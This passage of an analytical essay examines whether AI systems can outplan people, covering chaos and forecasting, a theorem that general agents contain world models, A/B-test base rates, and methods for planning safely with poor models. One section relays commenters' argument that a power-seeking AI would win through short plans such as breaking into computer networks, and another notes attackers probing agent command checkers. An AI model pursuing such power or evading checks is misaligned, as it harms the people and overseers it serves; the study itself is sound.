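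The Swedish chief executives' scores are weak evidence. One commenter pointed out that if a job requires several qualities, the people who get it will be only moderately strong in each, even if each one always helps. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on nine unrelated traits. People three standard deviations above average in overall ability would then be, on average, only one standard deviation above average in each trait. Raising a single trait from one standard deviation above average to ten would raise their overall ability from three to six. The Swedish scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average for chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for those with at least 250.

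Another commenter doubted that engineers and scientists think less far ahead than executives. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many companies focus mainly on the next quarter.

Barak and Edelman also argue that machines will find long tasks hard to learn. If a system receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, it finishes 37% of hundred-step tasks but only about 0.004% of thousand-step tasks. This is an obstacle for a system that learns only from final results, but a system can also learn about the long run from other sources. As a commenter noted, language models learn a good deal about how events unfold over years, although their basic training is to predict the next word.

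### Growth and steering

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In a chaotic system that stays within fixed limits, forecasts from different starting points eventually spread over the same range of possibilities, so knowing the starting point no longer helps predict the outcome. But wealth and technology have no such limits on the scale that matters here. They have kept growing over long periods, which leaves room for one planner to do much better than another.

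Barak replied that such a system combines a trend, which a fairly simple rule can predict about as well as anything can, with a chaotic part that amounts to noise in the long run. Complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so predicting the trend accounts for most of the achievable accuracy over long periods. Kosoy was unconvinced without a more rigorous version of this claim. She added that fast and slow processes influence each other, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what it should do now.

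Barak's reply is about forecasting, but a planner also affects what happens. Extending the past trend may be the best way to forecast a company's size in twenty years, but it won't help the company work out how to grow faster. Suppose one company makes slightly better decisions than another and grows one percentage point a year faster on average, while each company's growth varies at random by about ten percentage points a year. The better-run company is ahead about 53% of the time after one year, 64% after 25 years and 76% after a century. Nobody can predict either company's size a century ahead, but the effect of skill becomes easier to see over time, because the average lead grows in proportion to time and the random differences grow only with its square root.

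Kosoy is therefore right that chaos doesn't by itself make skill useless over long periods. But the better-run company in this example didn't need to plan a century ahead. It made slightly better decisions each year, and a person with good short-term tools might have made the same ones. Her objection is weaker evidence that machines would gain from elaborate long-term strategies, which is what Barak and Edelman mainly deny.

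Steering a chaotic system also takes much less foresight than predicting it. In the earlier game, where you repeatedly double a number and drop the whole part, a prediction based on one measurement accurate to within 0.001 is useless after about ten steps. But if you can measure the number after every step and nudge it by up to 0.003, you can keep it alternating between one third and two thirds forever without predicting more than one step ahead. Each doubling turns a leftover error of 0.001 into only 0.002, and your next nudge brings it back to within 0.001.

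Skilled pinball players do something similar. Nobody can predict where the ball will go after many bounces, so they catch it on a flipper, aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. A town can sometimes do this too, by choosing a junction layout it can adjust as traffic changes, but not for decisions it can't adjust later, such as where to put a bridge.

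### Winning with short plans

A machine with no advantage in long-term planning can avoid long-term plans. One commenter argued that an AI trying to gain power would use short, simple plans in areas where it was much better than people, such as breaking into computer networks. A reader of the essay on Barak's blog argued that showing that most elaborate long-term strategies fail isn't enough, because a machine needs to find only one that works.

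Barak expects hacking to remain a contest in which both attackers and defenders have AI tools, so neither side necessarily gains. Kosoy answered that even short-term goals can be hard to specify. For example, people may not be able to state exactly what "prevent hacking" means, so their tools may not protect them as well as the essay assumes.

The objection about short plans does not refute Barak and Edelman's claim about horizons, but it weakens the conclusion they draw from it. Whether a machine outplans people in practice would then depend on who has the better short-term tools, how reliable those tools are and who can act first, none of which follows from chaos theory.

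In a contest, a small advantage can also matter a lot. A commenter gave the example of an army that can predict the weather one day further ahead than its enemy. Its forecast still fails after a couple of weeks, like everyone else's, but the extra day may determine when it attacks. By contrast, a town that improves its traffic forecast by one day gains almost nothing, because it isn't competing with another town.

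People who use machine advisers may also become a bottleneck. Another commenter estimated that the head of a large company could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, while a machine could take in tens of millions of times as much of the company's data. The person can rely on summaries from short-term AI tools, but somebody or something must decide what goes into them. If the tools choose badly, the person decides without seeing what matters, and if they choose well, they are already doing much of the strategic work. The shortlist raises the same problem, since the engineer adds value only as long as she knows something that the software's scores leave out.

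Barak and Edelman are probably right that extra skill adds little to forecasts of details far beyond a system's predictable range, but they haven't shown that such forecasts make up most of what strategists do. Much of strategy is building up resources, keeping options open and correcting mistakes early, and a planner can do all of these with a model that is accurate only at short range.

### What a general planner must know

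A planner might not need a model at all. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without predicting a collision, and some AI systems similarly learn which action to take in each situation without making explicit predictions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour could come entirely from such reactions, because a robot can sense the world directly instead of consulting an internal model of it.

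Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that does reasonably well at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. Earlier results such as the simulation lemma show the reverse, that an accurate model leads to good plans.

The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent has at least two actions;
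- the probabilities of moving between states depend only on the current state and action, and never change;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the state fully, and its choices involve no randomness.

The agent's tasks are sequences of sub-goals, each of which is to bring about some state or action, either at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth, n. A task can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot could complete its task either by carrying out a series of repairs on a broken machine, in order, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

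An agent with failure rate f completes each task up to depth n with at least (1 − f) times the best possible agent's probability of success. For example, if the best possible agent would complete a task with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 completes it with probability at least 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state, and P̂ the estimate that someone could work out from the agent's choices alone. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any n above 1,

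|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) ]

The proof gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot will try to open a stiff door 100 times. Its first action must show whether it is aiming for at most k successes or for more than k. A competent robot that usually gets the door open will choose "more than 10" if k is 10 and "at most 95" if k is 95. If it switches from one to the other when k is about 70, it must have learned, in some form, that the door opens about 70% of the time. More attempts give a more precise estimate of this probability, so deeper tasks reveal a more accurate model.

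The table shows the largest error the theorem allows, in percentage points, when the true probability is 50%.

| Depth of task, n | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | 32 | 71 |
| 101 | 7.1 | 10 | 22 |
| 1,001 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must contain an accurate model if it does so on deep enough tasks. Richens and colleagues show that when the failure rate f is very low and the task depth n is large, the model's error shrinks faster than the table suggests, roughly in proportion to f/√n + 1/n.

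The theorem requires much less accuracy for rare events. If something happens 0.1% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of zero on tasks of depth 101 could still be wrong about its probability by 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the true value, and might treat the event as impossible. A planner can therefore perform very well on a wide range of tasks and still have a very poor estimate of how likely a rare event is, such as a flood that closes the main bridge.

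### Specialists and short-sighted agents

The theorem covers generalist agents, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that a planner can ignore everything irrelevant to its decisions. A navigation app that only minimises travel time doesn't need to know which streets are noisy. If it also had to find quiet routes, scenic routes and routes past a bakery, it would have to learn much more about the town. Richens and colleagues note that their proof requires success only at a small set of n composite goals, not at every possible task. But these goals test the agent's knowledge of a particular probability, which an agent with one fixed objective may never need.

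Agents that look only one step ahead needn't have a model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal it can reach with its next action, but its choices are consistent with any transition probability between 0 and 1, so no method could learn anything about that probability by watching the agent. A short horizon therefore limits the build-up of errors and may also let a planner choose well with much less knowledge.

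Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violate the theorem's main assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on different amounts of recorded random behaviour. However much data an agent had, it failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. But a simplified version of the researchers' method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the maximum task depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4%, much as in the theorem.

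This world was very small, and the method shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent's model can also be more accurate than its choices indicate, for instance if the agent searches the model badly.

### When the agent sees only part of the world

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the theorem's assumptions, proving versions for agents that act partly at random and for agents that can't see the whole state. Randomness makes the model harder to recover, because an agent can do nearly as well as possible by mixing several strategies without learning which is best.

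The result for partly hidden worlds depends on the problem's setup. If every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, and then nobody can infer them from its behavior. For example, an engineer who never receives traffic counts can't respond to traffic, so her actions may not show how well she understands it.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of bets about what will happen next. It finds that an agent with low average regret rarely picks the wrong side of a bet unless the two outcomes are nearly equally likely. The agent's memory must also distinguish histories that call for different predictions. If twenty cars are waiting at the junction, for example, the queue may clear quickly if a school has just let out but not if there has been an accident. A planner that remembers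 only the number of cars will lose some of its bets.

Bets at even odds generally aren't enough to recover what the agent knows. An agent that puts the chance of a queue at 60% and one that puts it at 90% will both bet on a queue, but bets at many different odds can tell them apart. Similarly, a planner needs to know only whether success or failure is more likely if the two always matter equally, but it needs the probabilities themselves if the stakes vary from one decision to the next, as they do for a town that plans both road markings and bridges.

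### The best possible planner and the human one

Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where learning such a model is impossible, no agent can guarantee good results on long tasks. This partly supports Barak and Edelman, because it rules out a general planner that does well on long tasks without an accurate model of its environment.

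But the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one, and people usually fall well short of that. Suppose a skilled person completes tasks of depth 20 only 30% as often as the best possible agent would, which is a failure rate of 0.7. By the formula, a machine with a failure rate of 0.6 on the same tasks must contain a model that is accurate to within about 26 percentage points for an event with a true probability of 50%. That model is crude, but the machine would still plan better than the person.

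## How often do real plans turn out worse than doing nothing?

To count how often plans do harm, someone has to measure what happens without the plan as well as with it. Most town planners can't tell whether a new junction did harm, because they never see what would have happened without it.

Every day, companies with large websites compare planned changes with doing nothing. In an A/B test, they show the existing page to some visitors and a changed page to others, chosen at random, over the same period. The visitors who see the existing page show what would have happened without the change.

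Comparing results before and after a change is a poor substitute for a controlled test. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes a two-week test on a property-listings site in which the new version got 2.06% more clicks per page view than the old one. Comparing the new version's second week with the old version's first would have shown a gain of 11.38%, because the two weeks differed for reasons unrelated to the change.

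### Changes to websites

A change to a website counts as a plan here because a team predicts that it will improve some measure, such as clicks or sales, and then builds it. Kohavi and colleagues estimated that about a third of such changes at Microsoft improved their target measure, a third made no clear difference and a third made it worse. In slides by Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016), a change counts as helpful or harmful only if the difference is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce.

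The thirds are rough estimates. Microsoft's central testing platform ran only 54 experiments in the three financial years to 2009, although the company's search engine ran many more on its own system.

Success rates elsewhere are mostly lower. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects several companies' rates, but warns that companies count successes differently and that nobody knows the true rates. The table also includes the 2009 paper's figure for QualPro, a consulting company that specialises in offline business experiments.

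| Record | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | about a third no clear difference, about a third harmful |
| QualPro (150,000 business ideas over 22 years) | 25% | 75% no effect or harmful |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% | 85% no clear difference or harmful |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 90% no clear difference or harmful |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 92% no clear difference or harmful |

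Most failed ideas may have no effect rather than do harm, but only the Microsoft row separates the two. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2021) analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. At most about 30% of the changes can therefore have harmed the measure tested, and some of that 30% must have improved it.

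Most of the gains and losses are also tiny. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues write in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026) that effects are typically below 1% and rarely above 2 or 3%. In a review of 1,001 tests by another testing company, the median change improved its measure by 0.1% and the average change by 2.1%. A few large gains or exaggerated results from small tests can pull an average up like this.

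At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search over a year and a half raised bookings per visitor by 6% in total, and the average successful change added 0.3%. These figures fit the 8% success rate in the table, since 8% of 250 ideas is 20 successes, and 20 gains of 0.3% add up to about 6%.

### Why do so many ideas fail?

One reason so many changes fail is that the products are already good. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that about two-thirds of promising ideas fail to improve the metric they target, and that 80 to 90% fail in search engines, which engineers have tuned for years. Fisher's model predicts this pattern, because a change of a given size is less likely to help when the starting point is closer to the optimum.

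Another reason is that people are bad at predicting the results. Before a test of six designs for a home-search box, 21 people guessed which would win. Three were right, about as many as random guessing would produce. The winning design raised referral revenue by almost 10%, so the choice of design mattered.

Kohavi's team also offered a polo shirt to anyone who could predict at least six of eight test results. For each test, entrants chose whether the first version was better, the second was better, or there was no clear difference. If 200 people guessed at random, about four would win a shirt. More than 200 people entered, and nobody won. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, compared with 2.7 for random guessing.

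Whoever wrote the quiz probably chose surprising results, so the quiz understates how well people predict in their ordinary work. But if teams could predict only slightly better than chance, their small changes would do harm about as often as they help, as they did at Microsoft.

### Treatments, lessons and prison visits

Medicine has the best record outside business. In the Cochrane review *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) combined 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. On average, the new treatments were slightly better than the established ones, with a death rate about 5% lower and the main bad outcome each trial measured about 9% less likely. They conclude that slightly more than half of new treatments prove better than established ones and that few are much better.

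The default for these patients was an established treatment that usually worked, so a new drug could do worse than that treatment and still do far more good than leaving the illness alone. The result therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of new treatments are worse than no treatment.

The near-even split also depends on which trials doctors run. A doctor who knew that one treatment was better would have no good reason to give patients the other, so ethical trials tend to compare treatments that experts cannot rank in advance. Trials seldom test treatments whose prospects are obviously good or bad.

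Education programmes typically produce a small gain that researchers can hardly distinguish from zero. In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) examined 141 large British and American trials with about 1.2 million students. The programmes improved results by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 52nd percentile. The average 95% confidence interval was 0.30 standard deviations wide, so for a programme with the average effect it would run from −0.09 to +0.21, from a modest harm to a useful gain. Such trials can show that programmes help slightly on average, but they are too imprecise to show how many do harm.

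Some well-meant programmes are worse than doing nothing. "Scared Straight" programmes take teenagers on prison visits to deter them from crime. Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine trials for Cochrane and found that teenagers who took part later committed more offences than similar teenagers who did not. The organisers had a plausible model of how teenagers would react, but they were wrong about the direction of the effect.

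### Late and over budget

Large construction projects have a much worse reputation. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 big projects in Flyvbjerg's data met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

These figures compare each project with its forecast, so they measure how far projects fell short of expectations, not whether they did harm. A project can fall far short of its forecast and still turn out better than doing nothing, as the town's roundabout did.

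Overruns make harm more likely because they reduce the margin by which the plan was expected to beat doing nothing. How often they eliminate that margin depends on how large it was and on what would have happened without the projects, which nobody can test with a controlled experiment.

### What biases the record

The tests leave out most bad ideas. At Microsoft, each idea had already passed internal reviews. Ideas picked at random would presumably have done worse. But teams also tend to test the ideas they are least sure about, which biases the results the other way. Kohavi and colleagues suspect that this second bias is small, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still had a success rate below 50%.

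Some plans are never tested, so harmful ones can last a long time. Doctors bled patients for centuries. Bleeding calmed patients, which looked like recovery, and doctors had no untreated group to compare them with. Microsoft's Office website replaced a yes-or-no rating with a five-star scale without testing it first. The number of ratings fell by more than 80%, and the company took eight months to notice, work out the cause and replace the scale.

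A test can also miss harm because it measures the wrong things. Microsoft's advertising team wanted to add three offers to the MSN home page and expected them to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. In a 12-day test on 5% of users, the offers reduced both clicks and page views by 0.35%. The company valued the lost clicks at more than the offers would have earned. The team would have counted the offers as a success if it had measured only advertising revenue.

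Slow effects are harder to catch. Kohavi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most tests last a week or a few weeks, so companies judge long-term goals by early signs, such as how often users return. Such a test could miss a gradual loss of trust, or make a useful change look bad because people haven't had time to get used to it.

Other harms are too small for a test to detect. Suppose 7.19% of visitors click on a button. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that raises or lowers this rate by a tenth, a company needs about 20,000 visitors for each version. Detecting a change of a fiftieth takes about 516,000, because the number grows with the square of the precision required. With only 20,000 visitors per version, the company would classify a design that loses one click in fifty as harmful only about 8% of the time. It would record nearly all the other results as "no clear difference".

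Chance can also make useless ideas look good. Suppose 10% of ideas help, and a test detects 80% of those but also wrongly passes 2.5% of ideas that have no effect. Out of a hundred ideas, the test passes on average 8 that help and 2.25 that do nothing, so about 22% of its apparent successes are false. Kohavi and colleagues give this 22% figure for companies with Netflix's success rate. If the tests are so small that they detect only 20% of the ideas that help, more than half of the apparent successes are false.

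Small tests also exaggerate effects. A marketing study based on 919 website visits reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison for buttons in three experiments, each with more than 1.9 million users, and measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. Large apparent harms can be false too. They describe a test of rounded corners on Wikipedia's donation box that seemed to show a 15% loss, until a statistician found that a software fault had assigned visitors to the two versions incorrectly.

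Testing systems can give a first reading within minutes, and companies use it to abort very bad experiments. Organisers of medical trials also stop them when patients on one treatment do clearly worse. Stopping early keeps the harm to people in the trial below what the plan would have caused if everyone had adopted it. But the measured effect may be too large, because a run of bad luck makes stopping more likely. And if a company leaves aborted tests out of its statistics, its plans will seem to do harm less often than they do.

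### A world model that checks commands

Software agents now make plans too, and some researchers propose that an agent should check a command with a world model before running it. This could help a lot when real mistakes are serious. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* warns, for example, that an agent learning on someone's live account could move money or take other irreversible actions.

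*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such a check can be trusted for agents that control a computer by typing commands in a terminal. The world model reads a script and predicts what the computer will display and whether the script will succeed. If the prediction looks good, the agent runs the script.

In the paper's example of what can go wrong, a clean-up script relied on a setting that usually gives the location of the project's files. The world model predicted the result as if the setting existed, but the real machine didn't have it, so the script deleted system files instead of old project files.

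Imgrund and colleagues tested two publicly available models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), on 700 short scripts written by another language model, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. They ran each script in an isolated environment with a 30-second limit, then compared its output and exit code (the number a script returns to report success or failure) with the models' predictions. The predicted output had to match exactly.

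| What made the scripts hard to predict | Qwen: exit code | Qwen: output | CWM: exit code | CWM: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names or structure | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Stray instructions inside the script | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Long computations | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Chance or timing | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Differences between software versions | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
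| State of networks and devices | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| All scripts | 91% | 48% | 77% | 23% |

Some of these errors would remain in a much better model. No model can determine from the script alone which of two simultaneous processes will finish first or whether a distant server is working, and no program can calculate in advance how long every other program will take. Both models estimated running times badly. In a test that extended the time limit to an hour, they underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. CWM predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts in that test, although 21% were still running after an hour.

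Many wrong outputs would do no damage, since the agent may not need the exact time a script prints. The exit code, where the figure is 91%, is closer to what matters for deciding whether to run a script. But CWM did worse than a model that always predicted success, which would have been right 87% of the time because 612 of the 700 scripts finished without an error.

Both models also tended to err in a dangerous direction, by predicting success. The other 88 scripts failed or ran out of time or memory, and Qwen predicted the right exit code for about 41 of them and CWM for about two.

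Suppose one agent runs all 700 scripts, including the 88 bad ones, and another runs only those that Qwen predicts will succeed. The second agent runs at most 47 of the bad scripts and wrongly holds back about 18 good ones. If CWM makes the predictions instead, the agent stops only a few bad scripts and may hold back more than 70 good ones. Checking with Qwen is probably better than not checking at all, but checking with CWM is probably worse.

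Even Qwen's check does harm if it leads the agent's owner to give up a better safeguard, such as first running the script on a disposable copy of the system. An attacker could also look for the kind of script Qwen gets wrong, and would need only one to get through.

These rates describe scripts that the researchers deliberately made difficult, so ordinary commands should be easier to predict. Whether a script succeeds also doesn't determine whether it is safe. Imgrund and colleagues tested predictions but didn't let an agent act on them. They knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a world model.

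### Agents with and without look-ahead

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu et al., 2025) compares two versions of an agent that uses a language model to choose actions on websites. One version picks each action directly. The other first simulates each candidate action by describing its likely result, then scores the descriptions and takes the action with the highest score. On tasks involving shopping, classified advertisements and discussion forums, simulation raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6%.

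The simulating agent failed at more than three-quarters of the tasks, but its imperfect model still helped it do better than the agent that didn't simulate. A method that tried out actions on the websites and then went back did slightly better than the simulating agent. That works on a test site, but a real shop may not let a customer cancel an order.

Look-ahead doesn't always help. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents that work with images and text a world model they could consult before acting. Some agents consulted it in fewer than 1% of cases. Agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received, and performance sometimes fell by up to 5% when the world model was available or its use was required. Good's theorem implies that an agent that correctly judged how far to trust the predictions would not have done worse on average, so the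 losses suggest that these agents misjudged how far to trust them.

Both experiments counted completed tasks. An agent that leaves a shopping basket empty and one that orders the wrong television both fail, but only the second leaves its user worse off than if it had done nothing. Tests that score the two alike can't measure how often agents do harm.

### Which plans have a base rate?

For small changes to a website that already works well, a reasonable starting estimate is that up to a third will worsen the measure they were meant to improve, and between a tenth and a third will improve it. Most effects in either direction will be very small. The closest equivalent in the town is retiming one traffic light. New medical treatments turn out worse than the established treatment somewhat less than half the time, but that is the rate for replacing one good plan with another.

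Rebuilding the junction is not very similar to either. It is a much larger change, and the town can't reverse it after a fortnight. The records of large projects show that the engineer should expect to miss her forecast, but not how likely the town is to regret building anything at all. Results from similar junctions in other towns would be a better guide.

Where a base rate does exist, the average effect matters as well as the share of plans that do harm. Suppose the town has nine small ideas for its traffic lights, of which three would each cut delays by 0.3%, three would do nothing and three would each add 0.3%. If the town adopts all nine untested, the gains and losses cancel, and it has paid for nine changes without reducing delays. If it can identify the three good ideas by trying each of the nine for a few weeks, it cuts delays by about 0.9%, even though it was wrong about the other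 six.

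## How can a planner with a poor model avoid doing harm?

A town that tests each change to its traffic lights for a few weeks can do well even if most of its predictions are wrong. It can't test a bridge that way, but a planner with a poor model has other protections. Each works against particular kinds of error, but using it means giving up some of the benefit that bolder planning might bring.

### Correcting estimates before comparing them

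Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, known as shrinkage, moves each estimate part of the way back towards the usual value of such designs. If true values have a standard deviation of σ, and the model's errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of s, the corrected estimate is

usual value + [σ² / (σ² + s²)] × (model's estimate − usual value)

The fraction in brackets is one half if the errors are as large as the real differences between designs, and one tenth if the errors are three times as large.

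In the earlier example, the town's present junction is 1.5 units better than the average new design. Its model scores ten designs, and σ and s are both 1. If the town uses the scores unadjusted and builds whenever the top score is above 1.5, it builds 79% of the time and loses 0.21 units on average. If it halves the scores first, it builds only 16% of the time and gains 0.04 units on average. More than a third of the junctions it builds are still worse than the old one, but the gains from the better ones outweigh those losses.

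If σ and s are right and the town can still leave the junction alone, Good's theorem implies that its plans then do no harm on average. But multiplying every prediction by the same fraction does little to correct errors that grow with the size of a change. For example, the model predicted that the 12-metre road widening would save 96 hours a day. Halving that still leaves a predicted saving of 48 hours, although the widening would actually lose 24.

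### Small steps that the planner can undo

Widening the road one metre at a time would protect the town from that error. The true saving from x metres was 10x − x² hours a day, so the town would measure total savings of 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25 hours as it added the first five metres. The sixth metre would lower the saving to 24 hours, and the town would then close it and keep the best width, five metres. The town would lose one hour a day while the sixth metre was open, and would pay to build and remove it.

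After each step, the planner observes the result, undoes the step if it did harm, and plans again from the actual state. If the damage from any one step is limited, and the planner always notices and reverses a harmful step before taking another, it never loses more than that limit plus any loss from undoing harmful steps. A planner that takes small steps also needs a less accurate sense of direction, as Fisher's geometric model shows.

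Even a very poor model can guide such steps. *CMAX* (2020), a blog post about planning for robots, gives an example from Abbeel, Quigley and Ng. A driver sees from the road that the car is too far left, and almost any model of a car is good enough to show which way to turn the wheel.

Some plans, such as building a bridge, don't divide into steps that are useful on their own. Small steps can also leave a planner stuck with a mediocre design when reaching a much better one would mean trying worse ones first. And damage that develops slowly may not appear until the planner has taken many more steps.

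Replanning may also come too late. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, review 163 works on the safety of systems that use learned world models. They point out that replanning gives no protection if observing a problem, computing a new plan and carrying it out take longer than the time left to intervene. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle out of view, so its model predicts a clear path. By the time the robot discovers the mistake, it may be unable to stop.

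### Avoiding predictions that have already failed

A planner that replans with the same faulty model may repeat its mistake. *CMAX* describes a robot arm that has to carry an object past an obstacle. In the model, the object is light, so the planner chooses a path over the top. The real object is heavy, and the arm stops partway because its joints are too weak. The planner computes the same path again, and the arm stays stuck.

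The CMAX method gets the arm moving without correcting the model's predictions:

1. The robot plans a path to the goal and takes the first action.
2. It compares the resulting state with the model's prediction.
3. If the two differ, it adds that action in that state to a list of failures and gives it a very high cost.
4. It plans again from its actual position.

The arm soon finds a path behind the obstacle. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (2020), the paper the post explains, sets the penalty equal to the number of possible states. An ordinary action costs at most 1, so the planner will take a very long detour to avoid an action on the list.

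Suppose the world has S states, no randomness, and W actions whose results the model predicts wrongly. The robot then reaches the goal in at most S × (W + 1) steps, because it needs at most S steps to finish as long as predictions come true, and it can discover at most W wrong predictions. With 100 states and five wrong predictions, the limit is 600 steps.

The guarantee assumes that the planner starts with optimistic estimates of the remaining cost and that some path to the goal always avoids the listed actions. If a robot's model leaves out the spring on a door it has to open, every prediction about the door fails, and the second assumption may not hold. When there are too many states to list, CMAX also penalises the same action in similar states, and the designer must choose how similar they have to be. If too few states count as similar, the robot can make nearly the same mistake many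 times, but including too many may block the only route to the goal.

CMAX guarantees that the robot will reach its goal, but not that it will avoid damage on the way, because the robot discovers each wrong prediction by acting on it. This is acceptable if a wrong prediction makes a robot arm stop short, but not if a town has to send lorries across a bridge to find out that it is weak.

### Using the model only where it is reliable

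In selective planning, an agent checks for signs that its world model is unreliable before it acts. Researchers have studied this in "Dyna-style" agents, which learn partly from real experience and partly from imagined experience that their world model generates. A selective agent gives less weight to more uncertain imagined results.

In *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested this in a simulated hallway. The agent must move right ten times to reach a prize, losing a point on most moves. It wins the prize only if it arrives when a status light is at full brightness, and then earns three points for each further move to the right. The light follows a fixed pattern that depends on the previous two steps, but the researchers gave the agent a model that uses only the latest one.

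Two more lights come on together when the agent wins. The model gives each a one-in-three chance of being on when the agent arrives and treats them as independent, so it predicts a win only one time in nine. In 50 runs, agents that learned only from real experience found a good policy, but agents that also trusted all their imagined experience did not, even when the model supplied only one imagined step at a time.

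The selective agents compared estimates that relied on the model for different numbers of steps. They weighted each estimate in proportion to e^(−u/τ), where u is the estimate's uncertainty and a smaller τ makes the agent more cautious. If τ is 1 and three estimates have uncertainties of 0, 1 and 4, they receive 72%, 27% and 1% of the weight. The estimate with zero uncertainty uses only a real step, so an agent with an unreliable model falls back on real experience. Agents that measured uncertainty by the variation among 40 imagined futures learned better than agents without a model.

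A follow-up experiment used ten prize lights instead of two and left the rest of the task unchanged. The model now gave a win a probability of one in 59,049, which was further from the truth and made its predictions vary less. Forty imagined arrivals would include at least one win 99% of the time with two lights, but only 0.07% of the time with ten. The agents that relied on variation in the predictions now did worse than agents without a model.

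Talvitie and colleagues instead tracked the highest and lowest results possible under the model, however improbable. This range stayed wide with ten lights, and agents that used it still learned better than agents without a model. However, the range can make an agent too cautious because it is calculated as if every uncertain quantity could reach its extreme at once. Another selective agent counted uncertainty about the status light at every step, though the light's brightness seldom mattered. It used its model so little that it did no better than an agent without one.

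Comparing the predictions of several models can also miss errors. The predictions tend to differ when the models are trained on too little data, but with more data, models that are too simple to represent the environment accurately may all make the same wrong prediction. In *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020), training a model to predict the size of its own errors detected such errors more reliably. The paper recommends combining both methods.

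### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A planner can also lower the score of any plan whose outcome is uncertain. This works against errors whose possible size the planner knows.

Suppose the model's estimate V̂(π) of the value of each plan π is wrong by at most u(π), and the planner picks the plan with the highest V̂(π) − u(π). A plan's true value can't be below this figure, so a plan can't do harm if the figure is above the value of the default. If π₁ is the chosen plan and π* is the best one, then

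V(π₁) ≥ V̂(π₁) − u(π₁) ≥ V̂(π*) − u(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2u(π*)

The planner therefore loses at most twice its uncertainty about the best plan. Large errors about other plans don't raise this limit, as long as the planner has an upper bound on each of them. Without the penalty, the limit is twice the largest error in any plan's estimate.

The road widening shows how the size of the penalty matters. The model predicts that widening the road by x metres will save 8x hours, and the town can choose any whole number of metres up to 12. The town only has data for widenings of up to 2 metres, so it subtracts a penalty from the predicted saving that grows with the square of x.

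| Penalty | Width chosen | True saving, hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 metres | −24 |
| 0.5x² | 8 metres | 16 |
| x² | 4 metres | 24 |
| 2x² | 2 metres | 16 |
| 10x² | No widening | 0 |

The best width would save 25 hours. A moderate penalty saves nearly that much, while the largest penalty avoids the harm only because the project doesn't go ahead.

*MOReL* (Kidambi and Netrapalli, 2020) uses pessimism to plan over many steps from a fixed record of past behaviour. It learns a model from the record, then changes the model so that poorly known actions lead to a low-reward state with no way out. A planner can search this model without restriction because a policy's performance in it is approximately a lower limit on its real performance. MOReL matched or beat the best existing methods on widely used tests.

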